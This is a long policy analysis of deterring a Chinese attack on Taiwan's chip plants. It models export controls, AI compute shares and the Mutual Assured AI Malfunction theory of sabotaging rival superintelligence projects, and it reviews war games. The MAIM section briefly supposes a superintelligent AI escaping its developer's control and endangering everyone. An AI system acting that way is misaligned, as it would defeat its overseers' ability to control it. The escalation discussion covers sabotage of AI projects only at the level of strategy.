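Leaders are more willing to give an order they can reverse. If Taiwan repelled the invasion, ASML could help restart the machines, and Taiwan would still have an industry to pay for rebuilding. If the alarm proved false, it would lose weeks or months of production rather than the plants themselves. Chinese planners know this, so they should find a threat to shut down the machines more credible than a threat to blow them up.

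But a plant that Taiwan's friends can restart is also one that China can hope to restart. The example in the previous section shows the trade-off. China held back there if it saw more than a 35% chance that Taiwan would destroy the plants for good. Suppose instead that the plants stop for T years and then return to full production, and that each year of delay cuts what they are worth to Beijing by 10%. With q as the chance, in Beijing's view, that the plants really stop, the threat deters China if

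q × (1 − 0.9^T) > 0.35

To deter Beijing, a stoppage must last a little over four years if Beijing regards it as certain, more than six and a half years if Beijing thinks it 70% likely, and more than eleven years if Beijing thinks it 50% likely. Threatening permanent destruction fails if Beijing sees only a 28% chance of it, the previous section's figure for a hesitant Taiwan, but threatening a shutdown succeeds if Beijing thinks it 70% likely and expects it to last seven years.

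The numbers are invented, but they show why China's progress in EUV matters so much. A reversible measure that governments are much more willing to use can deter better than destruction, but only if Beijing expects a long wait. A Chinese leader might expect a short one after accepting the 2030 date, or after concluding that chip shortages would soon bring ASML's engineers back.

A reversible shutdown would also be useful if deterrence failed, because allied governments could offer to restart the plants if Chinese troops withdrew. They could not make that offer if the plants had been destroyed. China could likewise promise chips to any country that resumed servicing the machines. Both offers would weaken over time if the experts whom ChinaTalk cites are right that machines that stop for lack of servicing will not start again. A long enough cut-off would then do much of the damage that its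 supporters had hoped to avoid.

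## How competition over advanced AI changes the incentives to attack

Threats to destroy or disable Taiwan's chip plants can deter China only if it wants the plants to keep running. That was fairly safe to assume while chips were mainly valuable commercially. It becomes less safe if Chinese leaders decide that the country with the most AI chips will dominate the others, because if China gets few of those chips, it might be content for nobody to have them.

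### Why chips might look decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country short of AI chips could lose its place among the great powers. If AI systems can do the work of skilled employees, the size of a country's workforce depends partly on how many chips it has to run those systems.

The military argument is about AI that can do AI research. In the scenario, a system does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its developer has enough chips to run 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The country that started such an "intelligence recursion" might reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before its rivals could respond. In the worst case, that country could then invent weapons that neutralised its rivals' nuclear forces.

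James Fearon, whose work on public threats McKinney and Harris used, doubts that last step. He gives his reasons in one of the five essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a nuclear power has so many ways to hide and deliver its weapons that no attacker could be confident of destroying them all, and that nobody could rehearse the attack. He adds that new weapons take time to build, however quickly an AI designs them.

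This is less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory from an opponent that lacks them, and mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that better targeting would help defenders more, since attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. But on his account, chips could affect who wins a war over Taiwan even if they never give anyone world domination.

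### Dependence and the expectation of future access

In Pham and Scholten's summary, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade restrains a state from going to war only while its leaders expect to keep their access to foreign markets and resources. If they need the trade badly and expect to lose it, they have a reason to fight before they get weaker. Japan in 1941 is the usual example. It had bought most of its oil from the United States, and once Washington cut off sales, its leaders could either go to war while they had reserves or watch the reserves run down.

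In the model from the first section, L is the chip supply that China would lose through war. Copeland's theory amounts to multiplying L by the chance that China would keep the supply if it stayed at peace. If the full supply is worth 10 and Beijing sees even odds of keeping it in peacetime, losing it through war counts for only 5.

American export controls lower those odds. McKinney concludes that the more Washington withholds in peacetime, the smaller the technological shock when a war ends all sales, and complains that supporters of controls do not seem to understand this. As he argued when defending the broken nest, controls also raise G, the value of the captured plants, if China's own chipmakers fail to catch up.

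These effects can differ considerably in size. The table uses the invented numbers from the first section: 100 for Taiwan's political value, 40 for the other losses from war and 5 for the value of the status quo.

| Situation | Lost chips (L) | Captured plants (G) | Chance of success at which China attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy freely | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Controls, and China develops good substitutes | 2 | 5 | 45% |
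| Controls, and the substitutes fail | 2 | 30 | 36% |
| Controls, the substitutes fail, and China could not run the plants | 2 | 2 | 46% |

The danger arises if China cannot make good chips at home but expects to make them in Taiwan. This combination is slightly odd, because a country that can't build substitutes for foreign machines will probably struggle to maintain the ones it captures. Chinese leaders might still expect to succeed, for instance if they thought TSMC's staff would cooperate, and McKinney himself expects Chinese engineers to manage eventually. But the more China's failure at home comes from a lack of foreign tools, the weaker his warning about the value of seizure becomes.

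### The case for controls

Controls also affect how well China could fight. Pham and Scholten, who think controls erode deterrence, accept that advanced chips support autonomous weapons, military command systems and mass surveillance, and that denying them to China gains time. This military effect could outweigh the effects that worry McKinney. In the dangerous row of the table, China attacks if its chance of success is above 36%. If controls had cut that chance from 50% to 35%, China would not attack, even though the controls had also made war more tempting. It is unclear how much controls have weakened China's armed forces.

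The evidence about Chinese AI companies is better. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces U.S. export controls from limits on single firms to the October 2022 rules, which targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI. The controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. Chinese companies adapted by using chips that complied with the rules and by designing models that need less computing. So the controls slowed China's AI development without stopping it, and pushed the country towards the self-sufficiency that McKinney fears.

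Pham and Scholten think the balance depends on when war is most likely. If the danger is greatest in the next few years, a technological lead now is worth more than China's dependence later. They assume the risk is spread fairly evenly over a long period, so they judge that the damage to deterrence outweighs the value of the lead. They want narrower controls that expire unless renewed and have clear conditions for removal. Copeland's theory supports clear conditions, because a government that knows how to regain access has a reason to wait.

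American policy in 2026 has not followed either side of this argument. Pham and Scholten report that the Trump administration lifted limits on chip design software in July 2025, moved to case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 AI chip in January 2026, and put surcharges on chip sales to China instead of blocking them. By June the administration had cleared H200 sales to around ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in August it was reportedly preparing to push for a near-total ban on ASML's sales to China.

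Selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them could in theory be a good way to deter an attack, since China would risk losing many chips it couldn't quickly replace. But Beijing also has to believe that the sales will continue, and a government that changes its rules every few months gives it little reason to. China is considering a rule against having advanced chips made abroad, which suggests that some officials have already decided they can't count on foreign supply.

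### Who would lose more AI if Taiwan's plants stopped

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI. The West relies on Taiwan for its AI chips, while China, by their estimate, invests the equivalent of the entire CHIPS Act, the American programme that set aside over $50 billion for domestic factories, in its own chip industry every year. They add that an invasion could reverse the West's lead and give China a decisive advantage.

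The West would probably lose more than China would. It uses far more AI chips, and in June 2026 the wafers that TSMC made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Fan reports that at the forum in Taipei that month, David Feith dismissed rumours that America would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months.

Even then, China might not overtake the West, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. According to figures cited by Pham and Scholten, the United States would start with 74% of high-end computing power and China with 15%, although the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. No comparably clear figure exists for new supply. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has grown quickly, but its hardware is less advanced.

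Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips typically last only a few years. If they last five years and shipments doubled every year before the cut-off, more than half of all computing power would be less than a year old at that point. With no new chips, about 97% of it would still be running after one year, 90% after two, 77% after three, 52% after four and none after five. If chips lasted only three years, 86% would remain after one year and 57% after two. Work already under way in the plants would add a few months.

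The next table starts from the shares above and assumes that chips last five years. Its production figures are guesses. The United States gets either nothing or 10 units a year from plants outside Taiwan; 10 units is about a quarter of what it would have added in the year before the cut-off. China's own plants make 3 units in the first year, and their output then either stays flat or doubles each year.

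| Years after Taiwan's plants stop | US, no new chips | US, 10 units a year | China, 3 units a year | China, 3 units, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 74 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 72 | 82 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 67 | 87 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 57 | 87 | 21 | 33 |
| 4 | 38 | 78 | 20 | 53 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 15 | 93 |

China overtakes the United States in the fourth or fifth year if its production keeps doubling. If its production stays flat and the United States gets even a modest supply from elsewhere, China doesn't overtake it in this period. Doubling would be hard during a war because Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign machines and parts, which suppliers would probably withhold after an invasion. A decisive Chinese advantage is possible, but it would take years and require Chinese industry to do unusually well.

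With no new chips, American companies could keep running their existing models for some time on the chips they already have, but their plans to build much larger models would stall within months. After two years, the United States would have nine-tenths of its starting computing power, compared with about four times that starting level if shipments had kept doubling.

### Halting production without capturing anything

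A government that gets little from Taiwan's plants might see an opportunity in this. Call R the value to Beijing of slowing its rivals' AI. It doesn't need to conquer Taiwan to gain R, because a long blockade could halt the plants, and so could their destruction. The inequality for a full attack becomes

p(V + G) + R − C − L > S

R is outside the bracket because production can stop whoever wins. A blockade with no landing brings neither V nor G, so if Beijing expected no political concessions from it, it would be worthwhile only when

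R > S + C(blockade) + L

Suppose China values the status quo at 5 and a blockade would do it 15 units of harm, not counting L, the loss of access to Taiwan's chips. If China has full access beforehand, L is 10, and R, the benefit of a blockade, has to be more than 30 to justify one. If export controls have already reduced L to 2, R has to be more than 22. The controls therefore make a blockade easier to justify, even though they give China no new reason to want the island.

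This is a serious problem for the broken nest strategy. A threat to destroy the plants deters a government that wants to use them or keep buying from them. But if a government mainly wants to deprive America of chips, destroying the plants would serve its aim. If Taiwan destroyed them early, as it would with an automatic trigger, Beijing would get R even if it lost the war. A remote shutdown would have the same effect, except that Taiwan's partners could restart the machines after a Chinese defeat.

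There are good reasons to think R is smaller than the harm a blockade would do to China. A blockade would hurt every country that buys chips from Taiwan, including many that China wants to keep neutral. It would also give the United States a reason to fight and to treat China's own chip plants as fair targets. Even with no new chips, the United States would have about four times as much computing power as China after one year and about three times as much after two. The argument for a blockade is strongest for a Chinese government that already expects a long confrontation and thinks it can build chips faster than its rivals can replace Taiwan.

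Washington can reduce R by making its AI industry less fragile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this resilience as an alternative both to racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and to restricting it. The paper's advice is not specific to Taiwan, but packaging plants in Arizona would fit it, because an attack on Taiwan would achieve less if American companies could finish their chips somewhere else.

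### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If Beijing wanted to stop an American AI project within months, Taiwan's plants would be the wrong target, because the project would already have its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues address this more urgent case in their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state can't safely let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect other states to sabotage such a project before it is finished. Governments that understand this should see little point in starting one.

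MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate, but MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the sabotage doesn't have to be a response to an attack, and that it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They hope it will hold back a race for some years, until governments can agree on ways to check what others are building.

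Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centres come near the top, and they think such strikes are unlikely to be needed. Above those are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep a crisis from escalating, they want governments to make the ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. They also advise against fortifying data centres, since a rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance. They compare this restraint to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

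They deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and say they are describing a situation that is already emerging. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise reads their argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. But they also recommend that states prepare more cyberattacks against AI projects, so their paper is also a policy proposal.

Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder does not include action against Taiwan, though they do say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Karl Mueller, in his essay in the RAND collection, counts chip foundries among the possible targets of a preventive attack. China might see stopping Taiwan's plants as more forceful than a cyberattack but less likely to start a nuclear war than a strike on American soil. However, it would be slow to take effect, and it would punish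 Taiwan for something an American company was doing.

### The critics of MAIM

Any such threat requires governments to know how far their rivals have got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A government that can't see a rival's progress may attack a harmless project, miss a dangerous one, or be surprised by a sudden advance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that the race itself causes the problem, which would exist without MAIM. They think inspections would help, and that states are more likely to accept them if the alternative is sabotage.

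Deterrence of this kind assumes that AI development passes through a stage that outsiders can both detect and stop before it leads to superhuman AI. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis says an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier limit if it turned out to be faster.

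The critics also say that MAIM has no clear threshold. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, since everybody would know if a nuclear attack had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the threshold, and add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the power grid could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold even though the generals haven't said how devastating the attack would have to be.

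The power grid example supports their argument less than they think, because Americans would know at once if their grid had failed, whatever they then decided to do about it. There may be no equally clear moment when AI goes from assisting researchers to replacing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that AI coding agents already do so much of the work of building AI that the early stages of this feedback may have begun. A rival would have to decide which further step justified an attack, probably with incomplete intelligence.

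Another objection is that sabotage may not be much of a punishment. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all RAND researchers when they wrote, observe that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may as well carry on and hope. If success would be worth D, the chance of sabotage is m, and sabotage brings an extra cost k beyond the loss of the project, then racing is better than stopping whenever

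(1 − m)D > mk

With D at 100 and a 90% chance of sabotage, k has to be more than about 11 to deter anyone. If k is zero, sabotage has to be certain to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government that raced anyway. Protecting the project would divert money and time from research, the government could turn to less dangerous methods in response to the threat, and its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes k depend on the higher rungs of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

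The RAND group is most worried that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early, and calls MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the bid for dominance is the coercive act. But both governments could believe they were acting in self-defence, which is part of the problem. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja also want transparency and agreed limits, but the two sides disagree about whether governments would accept those limits without the threat of sabotage.

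### Do short forecasts make an early attack more likely?

States have sometimes gone to war because they expected a rival to become too strong later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not go through with it.

Forecasters have come to expect very capable AI sooner. In the RAND collection of September 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, while Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that estimates of the time until AGI had fallen quickly, that many people expected it within a decade, and that a few believed it had already arrived.

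It might seem obvious that a shorter forecast puts more pressure on a country that is behind. But fear of a rival's AI is a reason for war only if the war would slow the rival down. R can be split up to show this:

R = D × π × e

Here D is the harm Beijing expects from decisive American superiority, π is the chance that America achieves it if nobody interferes, and e is the chance that an attack prevents it. In this example, D is 100 and π is 20%. The other numbers come from the first row of the controls table, where China attacks if its chance of success is above 50%. If Beijing expects the decisive AI within two years, the United States already has most of the chips it needs, so e for an attack on Taiwan's plants might be only 10%. R is then 2, and the threshold falls to 48%. If Beijing expects it in seven or eight years, the chips that matter have not been made yet, so e might be 60%.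 R is then 12, and the threshold falls to 39%.

On this reasoning, Taiwan's plants are in more danger if governments expect advanced AI in five or ten years than if they expect it very soon. If they expect it very soon, data centres are the more useful target, but the important ones are mostly in the United States, and attacking them risks nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it were clear that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

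Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, gives another reason to doubt that a faster race makes war more likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when nobody is sure what anyone else has, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Brundage replies in effect that a fast race is dangerous in itself, because companies and governments cut corners, and because a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's argument also requires the race to be open, but rivals who fear sabotage have good reason to hide what they are doing.

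*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, is the most systematic assessment of the risk. They listed the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and applied them to three scenarios. They found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, the country that wins the race is more likely to attack than the one that loses it. If the United States wins, its targets would be on the Chinese mainland rather than in Taiwan.

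### What leaders are known to believe

Burdette and Demelash also found that the odds of a preventive attack depend heavily on leaders' beliefs about AGI. The odds are highest if leaders believe it will bring decisive and lasting advantages, the newsletter Import AI reports. Mueller agrees that expectations matter more than the real state of the technology. A leader may attack because they wrongly believe a rival is about to become invincible, but will not if they wrongly dismiss that possibility.

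*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises about the US government's response to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the technology gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The exercises had no real consequences, so they are better evidence of how the belief affects people's reasoning than of what a president would do. In public, at least, American leaders talk as if the race were decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

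Almost everything written about China's intentions is inference. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be happy to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy its work and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

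China's chip policy fits that judgment. If the Chinese government expected the next two years of AI to settle the balance of power, it would probably not consider barring its own companies from having their best chips made abroad. The policy looks like preparation for a long competition in which self-sufficiency matters more than speed. That outlook makes a sudden attack to stop an American project less likely, but growing self-sufficiency also means that China will have fewer of Taiwan's chips to lose each year. If Trump's statements persuade Chinese leaders that he is right about what winning means, they could change their minds much faster than either country could build new factories.

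## How strikes on chip plants could widen a war

If threats failed to deter China from invading, governments would have to decide whether to attack chip plants. A strike could bring another country into the war or push the United States and China closer to using nuclear weapons. The danger depends on where the plant is, who attacks it and how far the war has already spread.

### American strikes on plants in Taiwan

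If American forces were already fighting Chinese troops on Taiwan, a US strike on TSMC at Taipei's request would add little to the risk of a wider war. Beijing would see it as one more American raid on the island, against a target with no role in China's nuclear forces.

If the United States were still out of the war, an American strike on Taiwan's chip plants would bring it in. McKinney and Harris warn that Beijing might strike American forces first if it saw the United States as a belligerent. If Taipei consented to the plants being disabled, Washington would have little reason to take that risk, because Taiwanese engineers could disable them.

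A U.S. strike against Taipei's wishes could also break up the coalition defending Taiwan. Taiwanese troops might stop cooperating with U.S. forces that were bombing their country. Under a 1960 agreement, Washington also has to consult Tokyo before it launches combat operations from bases in Japan, and a Japanese government might object to helping destroy Taiwanese property.

### Strikes on plants in mainland China

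McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to make and publicise plans for missile strikes on chip plants in mainland China, and named SMIC's Shanghai facility as an example. In the model, this threat raises L (the chips China would lose), because China could not fall back on its own plants after losing TSMC's. The threat would become more useful as China's chipmakers improved and the threat to TSMC alone deterred less.

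In this version, Taiwan's president would give the order. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and could not destroy China's, so Beijing would have little reason to mistake Taiwan's missiles for the start of a nuclear attack. But Taiwan buys many of its weapons from the United States and might rely on American intelligence to aim them. If Beijing held Washington responsible for the strikes, the strategy would fail, because it depends on the United States not looking like a belligerent. Some mainland plants belong to TSMC and South Korean memory makers, so an attack could also destroy a friendly country's property.

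The United States could also attack the plants itself. In *Denial Without Disaster* (2024), RAND sorts possible American strikes on China by purpose. The most defensive ones hit ships and troops taking part in the invasion. Attacks on industrial centres fall under "strategic cost imposition", or making the war too painful for China to continue. The categories overlap, since bombing arms factories also slows the replacement of lost weapons. That was much of the reason the United States bombed German and Japanese industry in the Second World War.

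Striking a chip plant would do little to stop an invasion, because chips take months to make and armies fight the first weeks of a war with weapons they already have. Chinese leaders would probably conclude that the United States had struck the plant to punish their economy or to prepare for a long war.

### Why attacks on the mainland are especially dangerous

Chinese leaders could not be sure where strikes on chip plants would stop. RAND quotes American planners who, around 1960, considered limited strikes on the mainland to defend small islands held by Taiwan, and who recognised that Beijing might think the aim was "to destroy their regime", whatever Washington announced. RAND also found many references in Chinese military writing to earlier American bombing campaigns, and to an American theory of paralysing an enemy's leadership, energy supply and factories. Beijing could therefore mistake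 a single strike on one plant for the start of such a campaign.

American forces could also hit China's nuclear forces by mistake. Defense Priorities notes that China keeps conventional and nuclear missiles together. In one war game that RAND reviewed, American strikes on naval facilities accidentally damaged infrastructure that served China's nuclear missile submarines, and the China team warned that the Americans were dangerously close to a nuclear red line. A chip plant has no nuclear role, but forces attacking one might first hit radars or command posts that serve China's nuclear forces.

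There is little precedent for conventional attacks on a nuclear power's homeland. During the Cold War, according to *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021), the superpowers relied on nuclear weapons to threaten each other's homelands and kept conventional forces mainly for places in between, such as central Europe. The Hoover Institution notes that no two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale conventional war. Ukraine has bombed refineries and arms plants deep inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, which shows that a nuclear power can tolerate attacks on its industry. But China might react differently to American strikes, because the United States could at least try to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, while Ukraine cannot threaten Russia's.

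American presidents have usually been cautious about strikes that could widen a war. The United States considered bombing mainland China during the Korean War and again in the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, but decided against it both times, even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons. MacLean's *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China* adds the example of John F. Kennedy, who rejected his generals' advice to bomb Cuba in 1962. RAND's *Mainland Strikes and U.S. Military Strategy Towards China* (2019) reports that strategists disagree about whether a future president would approve mainland strikes. One former senior officer interviewed for that study dismissed the idea as "1960's thinking, 1950's thinking".

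American military doctrine calls for heavy strikes at the start of a war. Foreign Policy's *Is the U.S. Ready for War with China?* (2025) imagines a war fought this way, in which the opening strikes alone use more than 33,000 precision weapons against over 8,500 locations. In such a war, Beijing might hardly notice the loss of one chip plant. But if the United States had spared the mainland until then, hitting the plant would break a limit that both sides had been observing.

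### Retaliation against plants in other countries

China's leaders might answer an attack on their chip plants by striking plants in Japan, South Korea or the United States. They could also strike those plants unprovoked, to stop their enemies from replacing Taiwan's chips.

The United States has promised by treaty to defend Japan and South Korea, so an attack on a factory in either country would make it much harder for Washington to stay out. If Chinese missiles were already hitting American bases in Japan, an attack on a Japanese chip supplier would extend the war from military bases to the civilian economy. South Korea might still be trying to stay out of the fighting. Its factories make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but China also buys Korean memory, so a strike on them would cut off one of its own suppliers.

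A 2025 exercise run by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shows how an ally can be drawn into a war over Taiwan. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports that South Korea first let American forces use its bases and airspace, then became a belligerent after China struck bases there. The China team also warned American allies that hosting nuclear-capable aircraft made them legitimate nuclear targets. Russia supplied China with missiles and launched cyberattacks on the United States, while North Korea mobilised.

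China may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons against a US ally than against the United States. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) describes a series of games in which China teams used nuclear weapons against the United States five times but against Japan only once. Most of the teams thought that a nuclear attack on Japan would be as serious as one on the United States. These results are reassuring about nuclear attacks, but a China team could still strike a Japanese factory with conventional weapons.

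Against targets in the United States, Beijing would probably start with cyberattacks. An attack on a data centre's power supply or network can shut it down, and Washington might need days to work out who was responsible. National Defense University's *How China Could Counter U.S. Intervention in War over Taiwan* lists cyberattacks on power grids and telecommunications among China's options for keeping America out of a war, alongside new conventional intercontinental missiles. Missiles would be far more dangerous because American officers watching one approach might not know whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear.

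An open attack on American soil could also bring Europe into the war. NATO's treaty covers its members' territory in Europe and North America, so it would apply to a missile strike on a chip plant in Arizona but not to one on the American base at Guam. In the Heritage exercise, where the fighting had stayed in Asia and the Pacific, the American team asked NATO for more military support and didn't get it.

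### A Chinese rush to capture the factories

If Chinese leaders expected Taiwan to destroy its chip plants, they might try to capture the plants at the start of the war. They would be more tempted to do this the more they believed the threat and the more they wanted the plants.

If China attacked, Taiwan's government would have to decide within hours whether to destroy its chip plants, perhaps before it knew whether it faced a raid or a full invasion. American leaders who wanted the plants destroyed would be under the same pressure, with even less information. If both governments waited, they might lose the chance, but acting at once would carry the same danger of a mistake as an automatic trigger.

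The earlier broken nest example gives a rough idea of what such a rush would be worth to Beijing. China had a 60% chance of winning, the factories were worth 20 to it, and it would lose another 8 in supply if they were destroyed. If an early landing cut the chance of destruction from 60% to 30%, the invasion would be worth 6 units more. But Taiwan itself was worth 100, so China would lose more than it gained if the landing took troops away from the main invasion and lowered its chance of victory by more than about five percentage points. A government that wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons should therefore care more about winning quickly than about saving the factories.

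*Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Washington has considered sending troops to protect the plants. If the troops arrived before an invasion, China could not seize the plants without attacking Americans, which might deter it from trying. But the president would then have little freedom to stay out of the war. If the troops arrived after the fighting began, American and Chinese soldiers could end up fighting each other for the plants.

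### What war games have found

In a war game, teams of experts play the governments and commanders, and referees or computer models work out the results of their moves. The best-known public series began with *The First Battle of the Next War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Its players could strike the mainland, but the designers left out nuclear weapons, according to Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*. This made the game manageable, said Becca Wasser, a participant who ran the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, in Insinna and Katz's *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’* (2022). But players no longer had to ask whether a conventional attack might lead to a nuclear one.

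CNAS ran two exercises of its own that included nuclear weapons in the summer of 2022, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes. CSIS then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the nuclear game that Cancian reports. Cancian and Heginbotham's *Lights Out?* describes the next CSIS game, which was about a blockade. The Heritage exercise came in October 2025.

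| Game | Run by (funder) | Runs | Assumptions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, 2022 | CSIS (Smith Richardson Foundation) | 24 | Set in 2026; no nuclear weapons | Taiwan stayed autonomous in most runs; all sides lost heavily |
| Limited nuclear use, 2022 | CNAS | 2 | China has a larger and more varied nuclear arsenal | China teams felt secure enough to threaten or make limited nuclear strikes |
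| Invasion with nuclear weapons, 2024 | CSIS and MIT (US Defense Department) | 15 | Set in 2028; rules on mainland strikes varied | Eight cases of nuclear use; three runs ended in all-out nuclear war |
| Blockade, 2025 | CSIS (mainly Smith Richardson Foundation) | 26 | Many different scenarios | Any blockade created pressure to escalate that was hard to contain |
| Limited nuclear war, 2025 | Heritage Foundation | 1 | Set in 2030, three weeks into an invasion | China held Taiwan; the United States used nuclear weapons first |

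In the CSIS and MIT war game, the most useful one for judging strikes on mainland plants, American conventional attacks on the mainland never provoked a nuclear response. Nuclear weapons were used in eight cases. In seven, a China team used them first because its invasion was failing and it feared that defeat would threaten the Communist Party's rule. In the eighth, an American team used them first because it wrongly believed it was losing. Cancian recommends that American war plans accept more risk in striking the mainland, and that Washington prepare peace terms that would not humiliate Beijing.

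The worst outcomes in that game followed American nuclear attacks on Chinese cities, or on military and economic sites inside them. Those attacks always led to a nuclear exchange that killed hundreds of millions of people. This is a strong argument against using nuclear weapons on industry in cities, but weak evidence about what would follow a conventional strike on one factory.

The American side was losing the Heritage exercise. During the third turn, its players had agreed on the rule "Don't attack mainland". By the fourth turn, they had almost run out of precision weapons and jet fuel, and they used nuclear weapons against Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland. The China team, which was winning, had never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first. Its members said afterwards that they would have kept fighting and might have responded with nuclear strikes on air bases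 in the United States.

Keay and Peters conclude that American reluctance to escalate was counterproductive, and some players thought an earlier nuclear strike would have worked better. One run with 15 players can't establish that, and the China team planned to retaliate, which counts against it. In both games, the side that used nuclear weapons was the one facing defeat. If that pattern holds, nuclear risk depends less on the loss of a chip plant than on how the battle for Taiwan is going.

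None of these war games is known to have tested a deliberate attack on a chip plant. RAND surveyed public games from 2021 and 2022 and found that American players struck the Chinese mainland in about half of those that allowed it. About half of these strikes were limited to a few coastal targets linked to the invasion. Players usually struck the mainland after they had run out of anti-ship missiles or after China had bombed American bases. They never deliberately attacked economic infrastructure, because they feared escalation.

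Games about chips have mostly left out war. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND exercise in which officials and company representatives faced a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. The designers ruled out war in both scenarios. When Taiwan gave in, the companies wanted to keep doing business with chipmakers now under Chinese control, while the government players wanted to restrict them. When Taiwan resisted, the supply of the best chips almost stopped, and the players had to choose between abandoning Taiwan and accepting a possible economic depression.

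A CNAS game on competition over chips also focused on economic pressure. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*, the China team bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to get better access to chips. The American team tried to persuade Taiwan to put leading-edge fabs abroad, but the talks failed and damaged relations between the two. Both games suggest, like Collins and Erickson's scenario of a forced sale, that Beijing could gain access to the factories without landing troops.

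Martin and colleagues complain that planning scenarios for a conflict over Taiwan do not treat the loss of its chip capacity as a likely consequence. Governments may have addressed this omission in private. Kumar writes that officials and think tanks in the United States, China and Taiwan now run games in which they consider what would happen to TSMC's factories.

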